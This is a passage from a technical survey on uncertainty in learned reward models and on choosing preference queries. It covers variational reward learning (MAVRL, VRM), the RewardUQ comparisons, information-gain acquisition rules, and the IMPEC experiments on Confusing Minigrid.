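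A random head on a frozen model can't express uncertainty about the model's features. Suppose the model computes nearly the same features for an answer with a genuine citation and one with an invented citation. Every sampled head then gives the two answers nearly the same reward, and the variance of the difference is close to zero. This would indicate high confidence that the answers are about equally good, although people might strongly prefer the genuine citation. More such comparisons would not help much, because no setting of the head can separate the answers.

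Random weights in an adapter let the features vary while most of the model stays fixed. Researchers have trained ensembles of adapters and fitted Laplace approximations to adapters, partly to limit reward overoptimisation. Zhou and Biyik's Kalman filter instead tracks a Gaussian over a low-dimensional subspace of the network's weights.

### Variational inference over rewards

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) uses variational inference to approximate a posterior over rewards inferred from demonstrations, rather than over network weights. An encoder network maps each state to the mean and variance of its reward. A second network estimates each action's Q-value, which is the total future reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The likelihood uses Q-values because the method assumes that the demonstrator usually picks actions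 with high ones. Both networks have fixed weights after training.

*MAVRL* (Multi-Feedback Amortized Variational Reward Learning) extends this method to comparisons, ratings and stops, where a stop means that a person halts the agent. Its objective resembles the weight-space ELBO:

Weights: Σ E_q(w)[ log σ( r_w(a_i) − r_w(b_i) ) ] − KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) )

MAVRL: Σ_m E_y E_q(R)[ log p_m( y | R, Q ) ] − λ_KL KL( q(R) ‖ p(R) ) + λ_TD L_TD

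In the second formula, m runs over the types of feedback, y is one piece of feedback of that type, and p_m is its likelihood. For comparisons, p_m is the Bradley-Terry probability. The distribution q(R) is the Gaussian that the encoder outputs, and the prior p(R) is a standard Gaussian. In the last term, L_TD is the log-density, under the encoder's Gaussian, of the reward that the Q-values imply for each step, so this term encourages the two networks to agree.

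A draw from q(w) sets the reward of every item at once, whereas the *MAVRL* algorithm draws separate noise for each step of a clip, and its encoder has no output for correlations between steps. Suppose two ten-step clips have rewards with standard deviation 1 at every step. With independent noise, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of 4.5. If all the uncertainty came from an unknown offset shared by every step of both clips, the offset would cancel and the standard deviation would be zero.

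The width of q(R) also depends heavily on λ_KL, because only the KL and consistency terms keep the variances from shrinking to zero. The developers tuned λ_KL between 0.001 and 2, along with other settings, so the resulting variances are not those of an untempered posterior. The published formula also averages over the feedback of each type instead of summing over it, as a joint likelihood would, so one demonstration can count as much as 64 comparisons.

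The experiments used simulated feedback in three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks. In each grid world, the model received either one type of feedback (64 comparisons, 1 demonstration, 64 ratings or 256 stops) or all four together. A policy then learned from the fitted reward. The table gives the policy's true return, averaged over ten runs and scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

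| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

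The last column benefits from more feedback in total. With a fixed budget of 64 items, all four types together scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3 on the three grids, while the best single type scored 61.6, 70.0 and 74.5. Some pairs did much better, and one scored 99.1 on the cliff grid. Combining types therefore helps when they complement each other, but spreading a small budget over all four can hurt.

Extra types of feedback protected against bad data. When the simulated comparisons were almost random but the model treated them as reliable, the return on the sparse grid fell from 80 to 20 with comparisons alone, but only from 100 to 90 with all four types. Corrupted demonstrations did more damage, reducing the combined model's return to 50.

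*MAVRL* took about 5 seconds to fit a grid-world reward, compared with about 155 seconds for Markov chain sampling. The tests measured returns and the accuracy of the learned reward, but not whether the reported variances were calibrated. The method does not yet use the variances to choose queries.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) checked the variances of the older method by Chan and van der Schaar. In 100 random grid worlds with known rewards, its 90% credible intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 89% for Markov chain sampling and 90% for Bajgar and colleagues' own method. They attribute the low coverage to the older method's single estimate of the Q-values, which ties the rewards to one policy and hides the uncertainty about which policy is optimal. The posterior also depended heavily on the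 weight of the consistency term, returning to the prior when the weight was low and collapsing nearly to a point when it was high. *MAVRL* keeps both the single Q-estimate and the consistency term, so its variances may have the same fault.

The Q-based method puts the variational distribution on the Q-values and computes the rewards from them. An encoder gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space, and nearby positions have correlated Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues consider these correlations crucial, partly because adding a constant to all the Q-values doesn't change the likelihood of demonstrations, much as adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change comparisons. The reward of an action equals its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best next action. The method approximates that best value, a maximum of Gaussian variables,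 with another Gaussian.

Policies trained on the resulting mean reward scored 70.8 in the grid worlds, against 75.4 with Markov chain sampling and −22.2 with the older variational method. On the Atari game Pong, the Q-based method learned from raw pixels and came within 0.3 points of a strong method without uncertainty estimates. The approach learns from demonstrations, so these results don't directly apply to learning from comparisons. Bajgar and colleagues warn that training constrains the posterior only where there is data, and recommend that the KL term include states the demonstrator never visited.

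### Variational inference over features

*VRM* (Variational Reward Modeling) applies variational inference to two hidden quantities in a language model's reward. The first is a set of weights for objectives such as honesty and helpfulness. These weights depend on the prompt and follow a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over shares that sum to one. The second is a list of features of the answer, which follow a Gaussian distribution. A decoder network computes a reward from samples of both, and the Bradley-Terry model turns two rewards into a preference. An extra loss pulls the objective weights towards ratings in the dataset, but removing it barely changed the accuracy.

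For every comparison, the *VRM* objective includes one KL penalty for the prompt's objective weights and one for each answer's features. Copying the dataset ten times would multiply the likelihood and KL terms equally and leave the best q unchanged. In the weight-space ELBO, it would multiply only the likelihood term, so the posterior would narrow. The variance in *VRM* therefore does not measure how much the model has learned about people's preferences.

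*VRM* still predicted preferences better than an ordinary reward model built on the same 4-billion-weight base. On RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 85.4% in the safety category and from 86.6% to 89.7% in reasoning. After reinforcement learning against each reward, Qwen2.5-7B had a length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark of 50.4% with *VRM* and 39.8% with the ordinary reward. Qwen3-8B did better with the ordinary reward, at 55.3% against 52.0%. GPT-4 provided the training annotations and GPT-4o judged the answers, so these results are weak evidence about human raters. They also reflect the quality of the scores, not of the hidden variances.

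### Networks that output a mean and a variance

Some reward models output a mean r(x) and a variance s²(x) for each answer. This resembles the encoder in *MAVRL*, but training treats the variance as noise in the reward. The appendix to *RewardUQ* writes the probability that a person prefers A as the average of

σ( r(A) − r(B) + ε ), with ε drawn from N(0, s²(A) + s²(B)).

More noise flattens the logistic curve, and with enough noise every prediction approaches 50%. A reward difference of 2 without noise gives a prediction of 88%, and so does a difference of 3 with a total variance of about 3.2. Answers to that pair alone don't distinguish the two cases, so the network has to infer the variance from how the pair relates to others.

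Training here maximises log E[σ] rather than E[log σ], so added noise can improve the fit, for example when people often choose the answer with the lower mean reward. The network can therefore learn a large variance without any prior. If people disagree about an answer, the fitted variance stays large however many of them respond, so it mainly describes aleatoric uncertainty. On an unfamiliar answer, the variance may be too small, because it is an output of a network with fixed weights.

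Training several networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the reward separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the means estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and the average of the variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. The same calculation would work with networks sampled from a variational distribution over the weights.

### What *RewardUQ* measured

*RewardUQ* compares four methods under the same training and testing procedure:

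- 20 small network heads on a frozen language model
- 8 LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head
- DPO with 20 dropout masks
- A linear head with a Laplace approximation

The comparison includes no variational weight posterior, and dropout comes closest to one.

The language models came from two families. Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, are general-purpose. Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion, are Qwen 3 models that other researchers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout needed more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion weights. The main training set was UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, and the researchers repeated the training on sets of about 77,000 and 273,000. All the final tests used RewardBench.

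A prediction counted as confident if the two answers' reward intervals did not overlap. The main measure combines the share of comparisons that a model gets confidently right (CT) with the share it gets confidently wrong (CF). If the model's accuracy is W, the score is

CT / ( W + 0.2(1 − W) ) − CF / ( (1 − W) + 0.2W ).

Suppose a model is right on 80% of all comparisons, confidently right on 60%, and confidently wrong on 5%. Its score is 0.60/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.58. With zero uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident, and the score would fall to 0.40. A model therefore scores higher if it is unsure about its mistakes. For each method, the researchers chose the settings with the highest score among those with a calibration error of at most 0.05 for the predictions and 0.01 for the bounds.

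The Laplace head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. Starting from a Skywork model instead of a general one improved results considerably, especially for the two methods with frozen features. With general models, those two did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features during training. *RewardUQ* concludes that model size and initialisation mattered most, and that most earlier studies could have improved their results by starting from a model trained to predict preferences. This fits the limitation of random heads described above, since a head can only reweight the features it receives.

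Larger models scored better, but with diminishing gains. Their accuracy generally rose or levelled off, but the share of confident errors fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. Calibration error differed little between methods and was typically below 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for bounds, although the head ensemble's bounds were much more poorly calibrated on the 32-billion-weight general model. Small models mostly predicted probabilities close to 50%.

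The ranking of methods deserves less weight than the finding about initialisation. The intervals extended two standard deviations on each side for the head ensemble and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Laplace head, whose covariance was already too narrow because it omitted the σ′ factors. A different multiplier would change which predictions count as confident and therefore change the score. *RewardUQ* also did not use the models to choose queries or train a policy, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a method's uncertainty would help with either.

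## Choosing which comparison to ask for

Suppose a developer can ask a person for one more comparison and has two to choose from. For both, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that the person will prefer option A. Every reward function sampled from the posterior predicts 50% for the first comparison, whereas for the second, half predict 95% and half 5%. Total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the predicted answer, is 1 bit for both, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. However, the answer to the first comparison is equally likely under every sampled reward function and so cannot favour any of them, while the answer to the second will be strong evidence against half of them.

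An acquisition function scores candidate queries to find the most useful one to ask next. A good acquisition function has to distinguish between these two comparisons.

### Information gain

The information gain of a query is the amount by which its answer y is expected to reduce the entropy of the weights:

I(w; y) = H(w | D) − E_y[ H(w | D, y) ].

Computing this directly is impractical. It requires the entropy of a distribution over all the weights, and a new posterior for every candidate query and every possible answer. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by rewriting it in terms of the answers. Bayes' rule implies that

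p(w | D, y) / p(w | D) = p(y | w) / p(y | D).

Take the logarithm of both sides and average over weights and answers. The left-hand side becomes the expected fall in the entropy of the weights, and the right-hand side becomes a difference between two entropies of the answer:

I(w; y) = h(p̄) − E_w[ h(p_w) ].

Here p_w = σ( r_w(A) − r_w(B) ) is the probability that A is preferred to B under one reward function, p̄ is its average over the posterior, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. Information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Houlsby and colleagues call the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

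For the first comparison above, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the second, the entropy under each reward function is h(0.95) = 0.29 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

In the earlier split of an answer's entropy, the second term is the aleatoric part, so the information gain equals the epistemic part. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give a second version that uses variances. For a comparison it reads

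p̄(1 − p̄) = Var_w( p_w ) + E_w[ p_w(1 − p_w) ],

with the epistemic part first. The total is 0.25 for both comparisons. All of it is aleatoric in the first, while 0.20 of it is epistemic in the second.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy version on three toy regression problems with complicated noise. Choosing points by the epistemic part of the entropy gave clearly better predictions than choosing by total entropy on two of the problems. The predictions were about equally good on the third, where the two quantities behaved alike.

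Another advantage of measuring information through the answers is that the score excludes uncertainty about the reward network that doesn't affect predicted preferences. For example, reordering the hidden units or adding a constant to all rewards leaves those preferences unchanged.

### Estimating the gain from weight samples

With M weight samples, the estimate is

Î = h( (1/M) Σ p_m ) − (1/M) Σ h( p_m ),

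where p_m is the preference under sample m. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use an equivalent formula for linear rewards, and Zhou and Biyik apply it to reward networks. It approaches the exact value as M grows.

With few samples, the estimate is too low on average. The second term has no bias, but h is concave, so the entropy of a noisy average tends to fall below the entropy of the true average. For the comparison worth 0.71 bits, two samples have an even chance of both coming from the same half of the posterior, which makes the estimate zero. The estimate therefore averages 0.36 bits with two samples, compared with 0.65 bits with ten.

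When the sampled preferences are close together, the expected estimate is about (1 − 1/M) times the true gain. All scores then shrink by a similar factor, which hardly affects their ranking but matters if a developer compares them with a fixed cost. Random error affects the ranking more. The highest of many thousand noisy scores is often high by chance, so rescoring the leading candidates with fresh samples is worthwhile.

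### The complete loop

For a variational reward model, one round of questions goes as follows:

1. Fit q to all the answers so far by maximising the ELBO.
2. Draw M sets of weights from q and keep them for the whole round.
3. Score every item in the pool with each set of weights, and compute Î for every candidate pair.
4. Show a person the pair with the highest Î.
5. Add the answer to the data and return to step 1.

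Step 3 takes less computation than the number of pairs suggests. A pool of 1,000 clips contains 499,500 pairs, but 20 weight samples require only 20,000 clip evaluations, because each clip's sampled rewards can be reused in every pair that contains it.

The loop is greedy because it ignores how one question might make a later one more informative. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, with a finite pool and no sampling error, the greedy questions gain at least 63% as much information as the best sequence of the same length. They also derive a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty in the same units as information, the developer should stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. This rule depends on the absolute size of Î, so a badly chosen KL weight could end the questioning much too early or too late.

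Chen and colleagues use a variant of this loop, called IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), with their Bayesian network. IMPEC keeps the clips already judged in a ranked list and picks the new clip whose position in the list would be most informative. A person compares the new clip with a few clips from the list until its place is clear, and the algorithm infers how it compares with every other clip in the list. Placing a clip among 50 others takes about six error-free answers but can add 50 labels to the training data. This saves effort if people are consistent, but one mistake can produce many wrong labels, and the likelihood treats them all as independent evidence. Chen and colleagues name sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

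### Rival rules

The next table shows how four rules score four comparisons. In each of the last three comparisons, half of the sampled reward functions give the first preference listed and half give the second.

| Sampled preferences | Predictive entropy (bits) | Volume removal | Variance of preference | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% or 5% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
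| 60% or 40% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 99% or 79% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Predictive entropy, h(p̄), selects the comparison whose answer is hardest to predict. This is equivalent to information gain when every comparison has the same amount of noise, because the second term of the information gain is then constant. Human comparisons don't meet that condition, since people answer much less consistently when the options are close. In experiments with Gaussian process models, Houlsby and colleagues placed a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, and predictive entropy did poorly on that dataset. It did as well as information gain on many real datasets, and they interpret this as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

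Volume removal aims to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. It chooses the comparison whose answer is expected to remove the most probability mass from the posterior before rescaling. For two options, this expected mass is 2p̄(1 − p̄). Like predictive entropy, it depends only on p̄ and is largest at 50%, so the two rules rank all two-way comparisons identically. Bıyık and colleagues show that a comparison between identical options therefore maximises the objective. In their view, volume removal works in practice only because optimisers get stuck at other, more informative comparisons.

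The variance of the predicted preference measures disagreement between models directly and gives the first comparison a score of zero. It differs from information gain when predictions are close to 0% or 100%. The last two comparisons in the table have the same variance, but the last is three times as informative, because an answer that contradicts a 99% prediction is strong evidence. Some implementations round each model's prediction to A or B before taking the variance. A comparison with predictions of 51% and 49% then gets the highest possible score, although its answer provides only 0.0003 bits of information.

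Thompson sampling draws a reward function from the posterior and acts as if it were correct, as the mushroom-eating agent of Blundell and colleagues did. To choose a comparison, one can draw two reward functions and ask for a comparison of the best item under each. This aims to find good behaviour quickly, so it doesn't use questions to rank bad items. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli use a related rule with a posterior over policies in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They draw two policies, run both from the same starting state, and ask for a comparison of the resulting clips if the policies behave differently enough. They also tried scoring a set of such pairs by how much each answer was expected to change the posterior, which takes more computation.

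Expected value of information is the most direct about its purpose. If G_w(π) is the total reward of policy π under weights w, the best that an agent can currently expect is V(D) = max_π E_w[ G_w(π) ]. The value of a question is the expected improvement in this quantity:

EVOI = Σ_y p(y | D) V(D, y) − V(D).

A question is worthless by this measure if neither answer would change what the agent does. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, apply the idea to robots that can ask for help during a task, and the robot asks only if the best question's value exceeds a threshold. (Their printed formula takes the maximum separately for each possible task before averaging, which would make every question worth zero, but their description matches the version above.)

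Myers and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is short-sighted in two ways. It assumes that the agent will ask nothing later, which undervalues waiting. It also estimates future rewards as if the agent will soon know the task, which is too optimistic. They argue that the two errors may partly cancel. The calculation also undervalues pairs of questions when only both answers together would change the decision. It can give each question zero value, whereas information gain would still give each a positive score.

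### What the policy needs to know

Information gain measures everything a comparison reveals about the weights, including what affects only the rewards of behaviour that no sensible policy would produce. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the waste with a food-collecting robot that has four steps and two plausible routes. Both routes pick up a cherry, one also reaches an apple and the other some corn, and neither reaches a pear. A method designed to learn an accurate reward for everything asks a person to rate all four foods, but the robot needs ratings of only the apple and the corn to choose a route.

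The same holds for comparisons. Give the four rewards independent N(0, 1) posteriors, and all six possible pairs have the same information gain, but their values for choosing a route differ:

| Comparison | Information gain (bits) | Expected value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Apple against corn | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Apple or corn against cherry or pear | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Cherry against pear | 0.22 | 0 |

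Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) first takes a set of candidate policies, each trained on a reward function drawn from the posterior, and finds the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then chooses the question with the highest information gain about that difference. The question need not involve clips from those two policies. Lindner and colleagues considered maximising information about which policy is best, but that would require a distribution over all policies and would waste questions on telling apart policies that are almost equally good.

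IDRL needs a Bayesian reward model. The neural-network version uses a Laplace approximation for the last layer, but samples from a variational q could serve the same purpose. Each sampled reward function gives a difference in return between the two policies and a difference in reward for a candidate comparison. If these differences are uncorrelated across samples, the comparison would probably help little in determining which policy is better.

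This focus makes IDRL dependent on the candidate policies. If none of them ever visits a rewarding part of the environment, IDRL has no basis for choosing comparisons about it. A reward model trained on such narrow questions may also be less useful for a different task or a later policy. Information gain about the weights is a reasonable criterion when the reward model's eventual use is unknown. Policy relevance matters more when questions are scarce and the task is fixed.

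### Near-duplicates in a batch

Refitting a large model after every answer is slow, so developers usually send out questions in batches. Simply taking the b highest-scoring pairs often fills a batch with nearly identical questions. The problem is worse with comparisons because one item with a very uncertain reward can appear in hundreds of high-scoring pairs.

Summing the scores of duplicate comparisons overstates the information they provide. Asking the 0.71-bit comparison twice gives a summed score of 1.43 bits, although deciding between the two halves of the posterior takes only 1 bit. The two answers together provide 0.88 bits, so the second adds only 0.17.

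Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the whole batch jointly:

I(w; y₁, …, y_b) = H(y₁, …, y_b | D) − Σ E_w[ H(y_i | w) ].

The first term is the entropy of all the answers together, which grows little when a new question repeats an old one. The algorithm builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the joint score most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible score. It must use the same weight samples for every question, or the calculation misses the dependence between their answers.

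Kirsch and colleagues tested joint scoring on image classification, using Monte Carlo dropout. On handwritten digits, joint scoring reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 for picking the images that scored highest individually. They then added two slightly noisy copies of every image to the dataset. With batches of ten, picking the top individual scorers did worse than choosing at random, but joint scoring still worked well.

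Joint scoring takes a lot of computation for large batches, since b comparisons have 2^b possible sets of answers. Kirsch and colleagues sample answer sets once there are too many to list, and *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) proposes an approximation that takes less computation. Using M weight samples also limits the estimated gain of a batch to at most log₂ M bits, or 3.3 bits for ten samples, because the samples represent only M candidate reward functions. Once a batch approaches that limit, adding a useful question raises the estimate hardly more than adding a useless one.

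### Pairs that people cannot judge

Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal would halve the range by asking the user to compare 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, speeds nobody could tell apart. Information gain avoids such questions through its second term. If every sampled reward function gives the two options almost the same reward, each one predicts that either answer is about equally likely, and the score is near zero.

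The robot experiments in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) support this. Choosing comparisons by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal and to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

The protection fails if the sampled reward functions predict strong preferences between clips that people can't tell apart. Suppose two clips look identical to a person, but half of the sampled reward functions predict a 95% preference for the first clip and half predict 5%. The comparison scores 0.71 bits, but the person can only guess. The model then assigns 95% probability to whichever half agrees with the guess.

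One remedy for comparisons that are hard to answer is to let people say "about equal", an option that Bıyık and colleagues include. Such an answer is evidence that the rewards are close, while a forced guess only adds noise. Another is to ask only about clips that differ visibly, which Wilson and colleagues do by measuring how far apart the two clips are in their states and actions. A developer can also penalize questions that people tend to find difficult when selecting which ones to ask.

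### Odd inputs that attract questions

Items unlike the training data, such as garbled text or a robot lying on its back, can have a high information gain, but a person's answers about them may reveal little about the behaviour that matters. The problem is worst at the start, when almost everything is unfamiliar. Houlsby and colleagues noticed that their method sometimes did badly on its first few questions, and suspected that the model had overfitted to very little data and was selecting abnormal points. They recommend choosing the first few questions at random and tuning the model's settings as data arrive.

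Restricting the pool is a more general remedy. Wilson and colleagues draw starting states from a distribution that can exclude irrelevant situations, such as a simulated bicycle that has already crashed. Lindner and colleagues' neural-network version takes clips from the current policy and the candidate policies. The IDRL score also helps, because the reward of a bizarre clip usually has little bearing on which of two good policies is better.

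A developer shouldn't exclude every unfamiliar item, though. A policy in training may soon produce strange behaviour because the reward model overrates it, and people should judge that behaviour.

### Errors in q that misdirect the choice

These rules all assume the exact posterior, but a variational model replaces it with q, and an error in q can change which comparison ranks first. In the earlier two-weight example, mean-field assigned the same variance to familiar and unfamiliar kinds of pair. If the mean reward difference is zero for both kinds, the expected information gain from a new comparison under the exact posterior is 0.03 bits for the familiar kind and 0.32 bits for the unfamiliar kind. Under the mean-field approximation, it is 0.06 bits for both.

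Houlsby and colleagues measured such a loss on a medical dataset. They chose questions with an approximate posterior and checked their information gain by extensive sampling. Questions chosen with expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian by matching averages and variances, gained 7.5% less information than the best question. Those chosen with the Laplace approximation gained 42% less. Neither figure applies directly to variational inference or to neural networks.

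There is some evidence that variational networks can divide epistemic uncertainty from noise inaccurately, though it comes from models that receive an extra random input for every data point. Depeweg and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty vanished as their fitting method approached standard variational inference, because the model attributed more and more of the variation to the random input. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that mean-field Bayes by Backprop fitted the training data well but divided the uncertainty inaccurately compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A Bradley-Terry reward network has no such input and can't make this mistake, but a network that also outputs a variance for each reward could make a similar one by treating disagreement between reward functions as noise in people's answers.

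The direct remedy is a better posterior. Computing information gain requires only samples of the predicted preferences, so a developer can replace a mean-field q with a full-covariance Gaussian over the last layer, or with Markov chain samples, without changing the rest of the loop. A simpler safeguard is to choose a fixed share of the questions at random. Some of those answers can be used for training, where they cover regions in which q is overconfident. The rest can form a representative test set, which the questions chosen by the acquisition function cannot. Comparing the model with a second one trained only on random questions then shows whether the acquisition function saves any human effort.

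## Experiments on uncertainty-guided queries

To test an acquisition function, researchers train the same reward model twice with equal numbers of answers, once on queries that the function selects and once on random queries. Most of these tests have used ensembles, dropout or a distribution over part of the network. Chen and colleagues used a Gaussian distribution over all the weights, so their experiments with IMPEC are the most direct evidence on whether a variational reward model's uncertainty can guide the choice of useful queries. However, the experiments are small, and chance could explain many of the differences between methods.

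### Six tasks with a misleading clue

IMPEC is meant to prevent what Chen and colleagues call reward confusion. This happens when the true reward depends on one feature, but another nearly always accompanies it in the training data, and the reward model learns to reward the second feature instead. The facts-and-length example has the same ambiguity.

Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, consists of six tasks in which an agent moves around a small grid.

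| Task | What the agent should do | Misleading clue |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Walk to the goal square | Still water in a glass it carries |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Reach the goal while obstacles appear at random | Still water |
| Lava | Reach the goal through a gap in a row of lava | Still water |
| Lava-Position | Reach a goal that can be in different places | The goal's usual position |
| Go to Door | Walk to the right door out of four | The upper wall, where that door usually is |
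| Fetch | Pick up a key and ignore another object | The colour yellow |

In the first three tasks, the water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents mostly walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success. A reward model may then learn to reward still water, and a policy trained on that reward can stop anywhere. In the last three tasks, the clue is present in 90% of the training environments but is unreliable in the test environments.

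The clips come from a nearly random policy, an expert policy and one in between. At most a tenth of them have low returns, to reflect the many real settings where failures are too expensive to record often. Clips that separate the goal from the clue are therefore likely to be scarce, and random queries may miss them. A good acquisition function should find them, because reward functions that explain the data differently will score those clips differently.

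### How IMPEC builds its ranked chain

IMPEC first trains its Bayesian network on randomly chosen comparisons. It then alternates between further training and adding clips to a ranked chain:

1. Draw M = 10 sets of weights from the Gaussian distribution.
2. For each clip outside the chain, estimate how much its rank would reveal about the weights, and pick the clip with the highest score.
3. Predict that clip's reward, and find the two ranked clips whose predicted rewards are closest to one standard deviation above and below the prediction. Ask a person to compare the new clip with each of them.
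4. Ask for more comparisons within the remaining part of the chain until the clip's place is clear. Clips that the person judges equal share a place.
5. Add to the training data a preference between the new clip and every clip at a different place in the chain.

The score in step 2 is the information gain with ranks in place of yes-or-no answers:

Î = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k P_m(k) log₂ [ P_m(k) / P̄(k) ].

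P_m(k) is the probability that the new clip ranks at position k under weight sample m, and P̄(k) is the average over the samples. The exact rank probabilities are complicated, so Chen and colleagues make P_m(k) proportional to the Bradley-Terry probability that the clip just above position k beats the new clip, multiplied by the probability that the new clip beats the one just below. They describe this as a loose approximation.

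Suppose the chain has two clips, with rewards 2 and 0 in every sample, and the new clip has reward 4 in half the samples and −2 in the other half. The new clip's rank then has an information gain of 0.76 bits, compared with 0.66 bits for a single comparison with the top clip. But finding the rank may take two answers, so it can provide less information per answer. IMPEC's score does not account for the number of answers needed.

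Chen and colleagues limit the chain to 30 clips, so a new clip could take any of 31 positions and its rank could carry up to 5 bits of information. Ten weight samples can register at most 3.3 bits, as explained in the previous section, so the most informative clips may be harder to tell apart.

### Returns under equal query budgets

The experiments compared IMPEC with a baseline of ordinary RLHF, which used random comparisons, and with two methods that chose individual pairs, one by information gain and the other by volume removal. Each method had 300 queries per task for Empty, Dynamic Obstacles, Lava and Fetch. IMPEC used 150 of them for its initial random comparisons and 150 to place clips in the chain. For the two harder tasks, Lava-Position and Go to Door, each method had 600 queries, and IMPEC used 400 for the random comparisons and 200 to place clips. All the answers were simulated,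 with little noise.

A policy was then trained on each fitted reward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each policy's true return over five runs, with the p-value for IMPEC against the baseline.

| Task | IMPEC | Baseline | p-value | Pairwise information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 0.10 | 7.33 ± 9.98 | 14.66 ± 8.41 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 0.09 | 5.34 ± 6.75 | 4.06 ± 6.03 |
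| Lava | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 0.08 | 13.33 ± 8.35 | 9.75 ± 9.39 |
| Lava-Position | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 0.01 | 3.60 ± 1.52 | 4.66 ± 2.53 |
| Fetch | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 0.26 | 9.93 ± 2.47 | 10.80 ± 1.51 |
| Go to Door | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 0.37 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.68 ± 0.71 |

IMPEC had the highest mean on every task except Go to Door, where all four methods did badly. Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong", which seems right for five runs per task. The large standard deviations come from runs in which the reward model learned the wrong goal. On Lava, for example, three runs with a return of 18 and two with −5 would give almost exactly the baseline's mean and spread. IMPEC's main benefit therefore seems to be that it fails less often.

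Pairwise information gain, which the previous section recommended on theoretical grounds, had a lower mean than the baseline on four of the six tasks, while volume removal had a lower mean on only one. Neither rule differed significantly from the baseline on any task, so these results don't establish which of the two is better. They also don't support the idea that information gain alone prevents reward confusion.

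### What the ablation isolates

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of IMPEC and ran each version 25 times on one task, which they do not name. A run failed if the final policy's average return was 10 or less.

| Version | Failed runs out of 25 | p-value against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Full IMPEC | 2 | 0.082 |
| Without the extra preferences derived from the chain | 3 | 0.161 |
| Without active selection: random clips, ranked in a chain | 4 | 0.267 |
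| Without the chain: pairwise information gain | 6 | 0.557 |
| Baseline | 6 | – |

The most important comparison for uncertainty-guided queries is between full IMPEC, which had two failures, and the version that ranks random clips, which had four. A one-sided Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p = 0.33, so a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time if active selection had no effect. Active selection without the chain had as many failures as the baseline. The best reading is probably that the chain and active selection work better together than alone, but 25 runs are too few to confirm it.

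The chain also changes the training data. With 600 queries on Lava-Position, the baseline's dataset contained 594 distinct preference pairs among 538 clips. IMPEC, which derives extra labels from the chain, had 791 pairs among 405 clips. Its training set therefore had a third more labels and more connections between clips, which may help regardless of how it selects the clips.

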